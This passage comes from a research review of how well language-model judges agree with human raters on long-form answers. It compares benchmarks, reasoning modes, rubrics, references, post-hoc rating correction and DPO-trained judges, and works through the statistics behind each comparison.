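| Medical reviews | 52.9% | 48.3% | 52.2% | 41.7% |
| Average | 57.6% | 52.5% | 62.4% | 48.2% |
| Average without surveys | 55.4% | 55.3% | 58.8% | 55.8% |

GPT-5.2 scores below Qwen3-32B only because of the scientific surveys, which count twice in the average. Without them, the two models are level. GPT-5.2's scores on the surveys are hard to interpret as judgement. Random ranking would put about half of the pairs in the right order, but GPT-5.2 got only 24% right on content. On structure, its score fell from 71.5% with a rubric to 15.4% when a reference was added to the same rubric.

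A swing that large suggests a cause other than incorrect judgments. The benchmark counts a refusal, an overlong prompt or an unwarranted tie as an error, and four surveys can take up more than 100,000 tokens. The published scores don't show how many of GPT-5.2's errors came from these causes. The survey data also cover only 41 topics, so a few failed prompts would noticeably change the score.

GPT-5.2's other results varied by task. It was far better than the Qwen models at judging whether a final answer was correct. With neither a reference nor a rubric, it was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 49.7% for Qwen3-32B and 53.2% for Qwen3-Max. It did worse than both Qwen models on creative writing and on the insight of medical reviews, where the labels depend more on the raters' taste or specialist judgement. The medical set has only 90 comparisons, so that gap is less certain.

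Qwen3-Max scored 4.8 points higher overall than a smaller model from the same family, and 3.3 points higher without the surveys, but it did slightly worse on creative writing.

### More reasoning before the verdict

A reasoning model usually differs from an ordinary one in more than its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues cite o4-mini's lead over GPT-4.1 on SciArena-Eval as evidence that reasoning helps, but these are separate models with different training. DeepSeek-R1 and V3 are more closely related, but the V3 on SciArena dates from March 2025, two months after R1. Comparing GPT-5 at medium and high effort is a better test because the model stays the same. GPT-5 scores 2.6 points higher at high effort.

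LFQA-E also shows modest gains for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 1.7 points on the English comparisons and 4.0 on the Chinese ones. R1 recognized 7.4% of the English ties, compared with 1.8% for V3, and this could explain much of its English gain. On average, o1-mini was 3.4 points ahead of GPT-4o but less than a point ahead of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has no separate reasoning stage.

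The main evidence that reasoning can make a judge worse comes from LongJudgeBench, where turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode lowered its average from 57.6% to 52.5%. As with GPT-5.2, the difference comes from the surveys. Without them, the averages are 55.4% and 55.3%. The model needs space for its reasoning as well as the surveys, so one cause could be unfinished or overlong outputs. The reasoning itself could also have led to worse rankings.

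Without surveys, average accuracy was nearly the same with and without thinking, but it rose on some tasks and fell on others. Thinking raised accuracy on the RealDeepResearch reports by 8.4 points. Part of the gain may come from fewer tied scores, which the benchmark usually counts as mistakes. Accuracy in judging whether final answers were correct fell by 4.6 points, although reasoning should be most useful there. Most of that fall occurred when the judge had a reference answer and only needed to compare the final answer with it.

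Thinking didn't make the judge more stable either. On the medical reviews, the number of verdicts that reversed when the answers were swapped rose from 19 to 34 out of 90. Long reasoning can produce an argument for whichever answer the judge starts to favor, and on a close pair the order may decide which answer it favors. This explanation is a guess, because the benchmark didn't examine the reasoning.

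### Newer judges and literature reviews

The strongest evidence on newer judges of long documents comes from LitReview Arena. Zhao and colleagues ran the same test with four models and correlated each judge's ranking of ten systems with the experts' ranking. The figures below are the correlations for overall usefulness, both without examples and with the matched examples that their LitJudge method selects.

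| Judge | No examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.467 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.636 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.770 | 0.952 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.809 | 0.976 |

Without examples, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the experts much more closely than Qwen3-235B did. On support for claims, however, GPT-5.4's correlation was only 0.370, below Qwen3-235B's 0.442. The correlations are also uncertain because the test covered only ten systems. For a correlation of 0.770, the 95% range is roughly 0.25 to 0.95. The results don't include how often the newer judges matched experts on individual pairs.

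Even a correlation near 0.8 leaves room for the error that Qwen3-235B made with human drafts, which experts ranked first. Suppose a judge puts the nine AI systems in exactly the experts' order but places human drafts in position *k*. The human drafts are then *k* − 1 places too low, and *k* − 1 other systems are each one place too high. The squared differences add up to *k*(*k* − 1), so Spearman's formula gives:

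$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6k(k-1)}{990}$$

The correlation would be 0.82 if human drafts ranked sixth and 0.75 if they ranked seventh. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.77 and 0.81, so they could have ranked human drafts in the lower half of the table. The correlations alone don't show whether they corrected the error.

With matched examples, the correlations are high enough to rule this out. A correlation of 0.976 allows only two swaps between neighbouring systems, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 must have placed human drafts first or second. GPT-5.4, at 0.952, must have placed them in the top three. Here a newer model and matched examples together did better than either change alone. As with LitJudge's other results, this one is uncertain because the examples may have included other experts' verdicts on the drafts being tested.

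The examples raised Llama 4 Maverick's correlation by only 0.04. It started above Qwen3-235B and finished below it. The benefit of examples therefore depends on the model, and a judge's score without them is a poor predictor of its gain.

### Research proposals: little progress across generations

Judges from 2026 still do poorly on a test of research judgement. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for experiments in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

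Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues kept pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores agreed with the labels on an estimated 77% of them.

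The 19 models tested were released between October 2025 and August 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. Scores did not clearly rise with release date. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank the models or detect a small improvement between generations. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, the best would have reached 60% in roughly two out of five such experiments. Fable 5 probably wasn't guessing, because it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. But the test does show that not all the current models are close to the researchers' 77%.

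Fable 5's accuracy also rose with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. A 12-point gain on 92 pairs could be due to chance, but it appeared with both methods. None of the other four models in this experiment improved with both.

Even with more reasoning, models systematically gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its motivating question, such as how to find attacks that existing tests miss. Researchers and models were both given a rubric with an instruction not to focus on this. Fable 5's overall score implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models' accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 points.

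Five of the models also judged with graded examples in the prompt. Adding examples to the rubric raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 48% to 54% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Both changes are within the likely margin of error. Despite being more capable, the models still drew narrow lessons from a few examples, often justifying their judgments in writing with simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

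### Why the gains become smaller

These results make sense if more capable judges make fewer errors of some kinds but not of others. A larger model is less likely to misread an answer, miss a contradiction between two sections or accept a false statement. The most capable models were far ahead on the misleading pairs in *REIFE* and the correctness task in LongJudgeBench, where the better answer depends mostly on comprehension or facts. The differences were smaller or reversed where raters chose which of two reasonable answers they liked more.

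A simple model shows how this limits agreement. Suppose that judges share a view of what a good answer is, and that this view conflicts with the majority of people on a share *s* of pairs. Each judge also makes random errors, so that it fails to follow its own view with probability *e*. It finds the human majority's choice with probability:

$$q = (1-s)(1-e) + s\,e$$

The second term covers the pairs where the shared view is wrong and a random error corrects it. As before, a single person's vote matches the majority with probability *a*, so the judge matches that vote with probability *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*). The table uses invented values, with *s* at 20% and *a* at 90%.

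| Random errors (*e*) | Judge agrees with one person | Two such judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 58% |
| 20% | 64% | 68% |
| 10% | 69% | 82% |
| 0% | 74% | 100% |

Each point of random error that a better model removes adds only about half a point of agreement with people. Agreement can't rise above 74% unless the shared view changes or the labels become less noisy. The judges also increasingly agree with one another, so a developer who sees two new judges agree on 82% of pairs could easily assume that accuracy has improved by as much.

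The LitReview Arena data allow rough estimates of *e*, *a* and *s*. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on 74.7% of pairs, which implies that *e* is about 15% if both judges make random errors equally often. Experts agreed with each other on 86.1% of pairs, which implies that *a* is about 0.92. Qwen3-235B agreed with experts on 60.6% of pairs, so its *s* would be about 32%. Removing all its random errors would raise its agreement with an expert only to about 65%.

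This estimate ignores ties and assumes that all pairs are equally hard, so the exact figures aren't reliable.

A preference that judges share can change from one model generation to the next. Llama 2 70B chose the wrong answer on most of the misleading pairs in *REIFE*, while Llama 3 70B, at the same size, chose the right one on 73%. A new generation can be trained on different data and different feedback on its answers, which may remove a preference that extra parameters would only have made more consistent, or may introduce a new one. A newer judge is therefore worth testing even if an older, larger one from the same company did badly.

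Some errors come from information the judge lacks. A more capable model still can't account for a particular reader's unstated preference for short answers, or check a citation against a paper that isn't in the prompt. Its newer training data may cover recent subjects better, so it would be less likely to confuse a new technical standard with an older one of a similar name.

The best way to decide whether a new judge is worth its cost is to test it on human-labelled pairs from the developer's own task. If one judge is right and the other wrong on a quarter of pairs, about 200 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement in accuracy. A 3-point improvement, which is typical of the differences in SciArena-Eval and LFQA-E, would take about 2,200 pairs to detect with the same probability. The developer should count refusals, unreadable outputs and overlong prompts separately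 from wrong verdicts, because a shorter prompt or a clearer output format may fix those problems without a larger model.

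## What raises agreement: references, rubrics and training on human labels

Even a very capable model lacks information about which points an examiner expected or how generously a group of raters used a scale. Developers can put this information in the judge's prompt as a reference answer or a rubric, correct the judge's ratings afterwards, or train it on human labels. Matched in-context examples also supply some of this information. The gains vary widely, and some of the largest reported ones have little to do with how well the judge assesses answers.

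### References help most when there is an answer to check

Chen and colleagues ran the same judges on LongJudgeBench with neither references nor rubrics, with each alone, and with both, so the two can be compared directly. The table gives accuracy averaged over the judges, counting Qwen3-32B twice, with and without its thinking mode.

| Material | Neither | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
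| Reports (DeepResearch Bench) | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| Reports (RealDeepResearch) | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| Medical reviews | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Correctness of final answers | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| Creative writing | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
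| Average without creative writing | 52.6% | 55.4% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| Average without creative writing or correctness | 52.2% | 55.5% | 54.1% | 53.7% |

Chen and colleagues report that references raised average accuracy from 53.3% to 58.7%, but only the first figure includes creative writing. With creative writing excluded from both, the gain is slightly larger, from 52.6% to 58.7%. Most of the gain comes from checking final answers. On the other material, references added only about two points, and rubrics did better.

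A judge without a reference has to solve the problem itself to check a final answer. A reference reduces the task to comparing two answers, so references helped weak judges most. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 40.2% to 79.8%, while GPT-5.2, which could already solve many of the problems, went from 70.9% to 82.3%.

A reference report is harder to use because two good reports on one question can draw on different evidence and reach different conclusions, so a difference from the reference isn't necessarily a fault. Reference reports still raised accuracy by eight points on DeepResearch Bench but made almost no difference on RealDeepResearch. There, people scored reports for logical structure, presentation and bias, which a judge can learn little about from another report on the same subject.

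Giving judges the same reference as the human annotators doesn't guarantee high agreement either. In LFQA-E, Fan and colleagues told annotators to extract the key information from the reference and check which answer contained more of it. The judges also received the reference, but GPT-5 matched the annotators on only 62.5% of comparisons. Every judge in the main test had the reference, so the results don't show how much it raised agreement.

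### Using both

On average, judges given both a rubric and a reference did slightly worse than judges given only a reference, because of the surveys. Excluding the surveys and, again, creative writing, accuracy was 61.3% with both, 59.2% with references alone and 55.2% with rubrics alone. Rubrics helped with the reports, references helped with the correctness task, and judges given both kept most of each gain.

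It is unclear why combining a rubric with a reference failed on surveys. Overlong prompts may explain some of the errors, but not the results for Qwen3-Max. Its accuracy on structure was 80.1% with a rubric, 82.1% with a reference and 49.6% with both. Its accuracy on the content of the same surveys was 75.6% with both. With only 41 survey topics, a change in how the judge used its ratings could have had a large effect.

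### Rubrics work best when they describe what raters did

Rubrics raised average accuracy most on DeepResearch Bench, by 16 points. Experts had scored each report for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, and the final human score was a weighted sum of the four. Judges without a rubric were not told which qualities counted.

Some of the improvement probably came from fewer ties. The benchmark usually marks a tied score as wrong, and judges with a rubric may have spread their scores more widely. The correlation with human scores is less sensitive to ties. It rose from 0.37 to 0.49 on DeepResearch Bench but only from 0.29 to 0.32 on RealDeepResearch, so the six-point gain in accuracy there may have come mostly from fewer ties.

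When Chen and colleagues added a rubric, accuracy fell for every judge on survey content and on medical reviews. The judges all saw the same small sets of documents, so this is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be. Accuracy may have fallen because these rubrics named qualities that the judges couldn't verify. The human rankings of survey content depended on factual accuracy, coverage and depth, which a judge can assess only if it knows the field. A rubric did help seven of the eight configurations on survey structure, which is visible in the text.

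Naming a quality in a rubric, such as creativity, also doesn't specify which answers people will consider good. Professional evaluators rated the creative writing for creativity, style and emotional resonance after eight hours of training on the criteria. A rubric hardly changed the language-model judges' accuracy on these pieces.

Rubrics added just as little in *LFQA-HP-1M*. Jahan and colleagues gave GPT-4o definitions of nine qualities, including completeness, coherence and factuality, and its agreement with people rose from 69.4% to 69.8%, or about five more verdicts that matched the human label on a test of this size. Most of the human labels came from votes by forum users who had no rubric.

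The definitions given to GPT-4o also didn't specify how much each quality mattered. In Jahan and colleagues' regression on the human choices, relevance had a weight of −0.31, so when the other scores were equal, people tended to prefer the answer that a model had rated less relevant. The researchers suggest that long, detailed answers scored well on relevance but put readers off. The negative weight could also be a statistical artefact, because models scored both relevance and coherence and the two scores probably overlap. Either way, a judge that rewards all nine qualities would not reproduce these choices.

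### More detailed scoring instructions

Xian and colleagues used a GPT-4 model to score single answers, comparing a coarse prompt with a fine-grained one that gave fuller instructions. One of their templates has separate scores for accuracy and informativeness and defines each star rating, from one star for incorrect information to five for perfectly correct information.

The table shows the average correlation with human ratings over the answers of seven models, with each model counted equally.

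| Questions | Coarse | Fine-grained | Models with a higher correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | 0.41 | 0.55 | 6 of 7 |
| ANTIQUE (open-ended questions) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 7 of 7 |
| WikiEval (questions about Wikipedia pages) | 0.48 | 0.46 | 3 of 7 |

The ASQA and WikiEval correlations come from about 50 answers per model, so the individual figures are imprecise. But the gains on ASQA and ANTIQUE are consistent enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. WikiEval showed no gain, and the judge still correlated less with human preferences there than ROUGE-L did.

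The written criteria seem to matter more than their place in the prompt. Xian and colleagues also tried nine versions of a prompt for GPT-4o and measured the change in Kendall's correlation, which compares how two sets of scores rank the same answers. The version with a task description, a description of the data, an output format and criteria raised the correlation by 0.117 on average, compared with 0.055 without the criteria. Shortening the criteria reduced another version's gain from 0.114 to 0.082. Versions with all four parts in full, but in different orders, had gains between 0.095 and 0.124.

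No version worked for everything, and all nine prompts lowered the correlation on answers written by Mistral-7B. Fine-grained scoring also made GPT-4o tend to give higher scores to answers with rarer words. Human ratings showed no clear preference for rarer words on two of the three datasets.

### Correcting ratings after the judge has given them

A developer can also leave the prompt alone and translate the judge's ratings into the ones people would have given. Van den Burg and colleagues do this with a small set of items that both the judge and people have rated. They write each rating as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen category, and put the judge's rows in a matrix *Z* and the human rows in *Y*. They then fit:

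$$\hat{W} = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top Y$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because each row contains a single 1, the formula reduces to counting. For items with a given judge rating, the corresponding row of *W* gives the share that people put in each category. The method then replaces that rating with the most common human one.

Suppose a judge and a person have both rated 100 summaries.

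| Judge's rating | Summaries | Person gave 3 | Person gave 4 | Person gave 5 | Corrected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 60 | 6 | 12 | 42 | 5 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 16 | 5 |

The correction raises the judge's agreement with the person from 37% of summaries (9 + 12 + 16) to 67% (9 + 42 + 16). The judge was stricter than the person, and the correction removes most of that difference.

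However, the judge hasn't become any better at telling good summaries from bad ones. It now gives the same rating to 80 of the 100, including some it could previously tell apart. A program that always answered 5 would match the person 64% of the time. If the person had given 5 to nine of the summaries in the top row and 3 to only six, the correction would turn every rating into a 5. Accuracy would still be 67%, but the ratings couldn't be used to rank the summaries.

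The published results show both real translation between labels and signs of this problem. In one task, a nurse had labelled many questions "not medical" where the judges tended to answer "non-serious". The correction learned to replace "non-serious" with "not medical", and Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 5.6% to 79.9%. On the fluency of summaries, the three judges started between 2.6% and 4.5% and all finished at about 80%. The correction most likely gives nearly every item the most common human rating, since different judges ended up so close together. The score for always choosing that rating would settle the question, but the main results don't include it.

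### A 117% gain that is really ten points

Van den Burg and colleagues report that correction improved agreement by an average of 142% across 29 tasks and three judges, and by 117% for Claude 3 Sonnet. These figures are averages of relative gains, so tasks with very low starting scores dominate them. For example, a rise from 4.5% to 79.7% counts as a gain of almost 1,700%.

Claude 3 Sonnet's average accuracy rose from 52.1% to 62.5%. Half of that increase came from two tasks, the nurse's labels and the fluency of summaries. On the other 27 tasks, the average relative gain was about 14%, which is still useful given that the method needs at most 100 labelled items per task and no change to the model. On the nurse's labels, one or two examples of each category produced most of the improvement.

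A correction fitted to one dataset can sometimes work on similar ones. Van den Burg and colleagues fitted a correction to one dataset's ratings of how coherent the reasoning was, then applied it to three others that used the same scale. On the mathematical reasoning dataset, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 65.1%, compared with 62.1% using a correction fitted to that dataset.

On LLMBar, where the judge chooses between two answers, the correction method left the accuracy of all three judges unchanged. If a judge is right more than half the time when it picks A and also when it picks B, the most common human label for each verdict is the verdict itself, so the method doesn't change it. Improving pairwise agreement requires information about individual answers, such as their length, or about the judge's confidence in each verdict.

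In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), Huang, Qiu and Sala had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short programs, each of which scores an answer by a different rule, such as whether it stays on topic. For each dataset, they used 500 labelled pairs to discard programs that did worse than chance, keep the best of the rest, decide when each should abstain, and weight their votes. Across five preference datasets, the programs averaged 78.1% agreement with the labels, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with thinking.

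The programs were more useful when combined with a weak judge. When the programs decided the clear cases and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, decided the uncertain ones, accuracy was 5 points higher than with that model alone, and evaluation ran almost three times as fast. The gains Huang and colleagues highlight are all for small models, so they don't show that a strong judge would benefit.

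### Training a small judge on human verdicts

Training changes the model's weights, so it can teach a judge patterns that wouldn't fit in a prompt or a table of corrections. Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter open model, on the human choices in *LLMAdBench*. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. In this case the outputs are the verdicts A, B and tie. If a person chose B, the model trains on two pairs, one in which B should beat A and one in which B should beat a tie. For each pair, training reduces the loss:

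$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here *y_w* is the person's verdict and *y_l* is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a verdict, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model can move from the original.

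At the start π equals π₀, so the expression in brackets is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the original model gave A a probability of 50% and B 30%, and training reverses these, the expression rises to about 1.02 and the loss falls to 0.64. Over thousands of pairs, these small changes make the model more likely to choose as people did.

Ai and colleagues also trained on every comparison with the answers swapped, so that the judge wouldn't learn to favor one position. They trained separately for advertisements with and without a "sponsored" label, and tested on conversations that weren't in the training data. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 50.5% on labeled advertisements and from 36.5% to 55.8% on unlabeled ones. The best untrained judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored 48.1% and 50.3%. Most of the improvement came in the first two of five passes through the data.

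### What the trained judge learned

The trained judge's lead over GPT-5.4 comes entirely from comparisons that people called a tie. The next table separates these from the comparisons in which people had a preference.

| Judge | Labeled, preference | Labeled, tie | Unlabeled, preference | Unlabeled, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 49.1% | 5.8% | 39.5% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 58.2% | 20.5% | 56.4% | 52.5% |
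| GPT-5.4 | 59.2% | 3.6% | 60.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.7% | 26.5% | 52.3% | 38.2% |

When people preferred one version, GPT-5.4 picked it more often than the trained judge did, and the gap was clear for unlabeled advertisements. But GPT-5.4 identified almost none of the ties, which made up about 17% to 20% of the test, as inferred from the published scores. The trained judge was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at choosing the preferred version.

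The results also differ by question. On overall preference for unlabeled advertisements, the trained judge scored 59.1% and the best untrained judge 55.3%. For labeled ones, GPT-5.4 scored 55.1% and the trained judge 53.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer who only needs to know which version people prefer overall would gain less from training than the main scores suggest.

Advertising is also an unusually easy setting for this kind of learning. The two answers differ only in the advertisement, so a judge can do well by learning which of two positions people usually choose on each question. A simple table of those choices might do as well as the trained model, but Ai and colleagues don't report one. Two research reports on the same question differ in hundreds of ways, so a judge couldn't use a short table to pick the better one.

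The margins are probably less certain than the published tests indicate. The test set has about twice as many rows as a fifth of the human labels would provide, and A and B are equally common in it, which suggests that each comparison appears in both orders. The reversed copy adds little independent evidence. The comparisons also come from only about 52 conversations. The lead on unlabeled advertisements is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the 2.4-point lead on labeled ones may not be.

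Training on long answers has been less successful. Jahan and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small text classifier, on about 3,550 human comparisons. It agreed with people 66.4% of the time, while the three untrained judges in the same test agreed 68% to 69% of the time. In the 2023 study by Xu and colleagues, a fine-tuned GPT-3 did about as well as always choosing the longer answer. Both trained models were much weaker than a current language model, so these results don't show how well a strong judge would do after training.

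### Judges trained for grading in general

Developers can also use a model that someone else has trained to grade answers. Fan and colleagues tested seven of these on LFQA-E. Auto-J and the two Prometheus models are language models trained to evaluate text. The Skywork models are reward models, which give each answer a numerical score, and the RM-R1 models write out their reasoning before choosing the better answer.

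| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-J 6B, bilingual | 66.8% | 51.9% |
| RM-R1 14B, based on a DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | 65.7% | 53.2% |
| RM-R1 14B, based on Qwen2.5-Instruct | 64.9% | 51.9% |
| Prometheus 7B | 64.2% | 50.1% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 60.8% | 49.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma 27B | 56.0% | 48.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama 8B | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, not trained specifically for grading | 64.8% | 60.1% |
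| Always choosing the longer answer | 42.8% | 52.6% |

A 6-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-5 by two points in English but trailed it by eight in Chinese, where it did no better than always choosing the longer answer. The Chinese exam questions and the English forum questions differ in subject as well as language, so either difference could explain the reversal.

The Skywork models score low partly because LFQA-E includes ties. A reward model gives two answers the same score only by chance, so it misses almost every tie. Skywork-Reward-Gemma scored 75.3% on RewardBench, a common test for reward models, but averaged 52.2% on LFQA-E. Ties and deliberately close pairs could explain much of that difference.

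### Training without human labels

An improvement after training doesn't prove that a judge has learned human preferences. Fan and colleagues also used test-time reinforcement learning, which needs no human labels. The model answered each question 32 times, and training rewarded the outputs that agreed with its most common verdict.

On the English comparisons, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 60.6% to 68.2%, and of the 3B version from 59.7% to 63.9%. A variant that kept the outputs more varied reached 68.6% with the 7B model and 66.5% with the 3B model. The trained 7B model scored higher than GPT-5 and all the specialised judges, but its training used the test questions, without their labels.

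The method gave the model no new information about what people wanted, so it probably worked by making the model's verdicts less random. It may also have trained the model to avoid ties. Macro-F1 would show whether it did, but Fan and colleagues report only accuracy for these models. The 32 verdicts soon became identical, and after that the model could learn nothing more from their majority.

Anyone who trains a judge on human labels could use the same method as a control. If the method raises agreement as much as training on the labels does, the judge has learned little about people's preferences from the labels.

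### What the labels cost

Human labels on long answers are slow to collect. Annotators for LFQA-E needed about seven minutes per comparison and earned $2 per question, with four to six comparisons each. For RealDeepResearch, Chen and colleagues paid two or three annotators per report to score 640 reports, at a total cost of about $2,260, or roughly $3.50 per report. The medical reviews were much more expensive. Eight graduate students earned a total of 58,000 yuan at about 100 yuan an hour, which is about 580 hours of work.

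If each label takes seven minutes, the 100 labels for a rating correction would take about 12 hours, and the 500 pairs for *Codifying the Judge* about 58 hours. The 3,550 comparisons that Jahan and colleagues used for training would take over 400 hours. The training data in *LLMAdBench* covers about 1,240 pairs of answers for each type of advertisement, with six verdicts on each pair.

Using references and rubrics requires no preference labels, but preparing them takes human work. A developer can write one rubric for a whole task, while every question needs its own reference. For LFQA-E, Fan and colleagues took references from exam answers and top-ranked forum posts, had two annotators check each one, and discarded any that either annotator considered invalid. A research report has no ready-made answer key, so an expert would have to write the reference or at least list the points that a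 good report should cover. The developer also needs some labelled pairs to check whether the reference or rubric helps, since both lowered accuracy on some material.

### Whose preferences the judge learns

A judge trained on human labels learns the habits of the people who gave them. Twelve students and researchers from universities in the United States, Canada and China provided all the labels in *LLMAdBench*. Ai and colleagues used separate conversations for training and testing, but the labels for both came from the same group of raters. Part of the trained judge's advantage could therefore come from learning how these twelve people use the tie option, which other readers may use differently.

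The same risk applies to corrections. The correction fitted to the nurse's labels learned where one nurse draws the line between a minor medical question and a non-medical one, and another nurse might draw it elsewhere. The risk is smaller with a rubric, because a developer can read it and notice, for example, that it gives no weight to factual accuracy.

Testing on new raters would measure how much of the gain is specific to the original group. With twelve raters, a developer could train the judge on labels from eight and test it on new questions labelled by all twelve. If the judge then agrees much more with the first eight than with the other four, it has mainly learned the habits of those eight.
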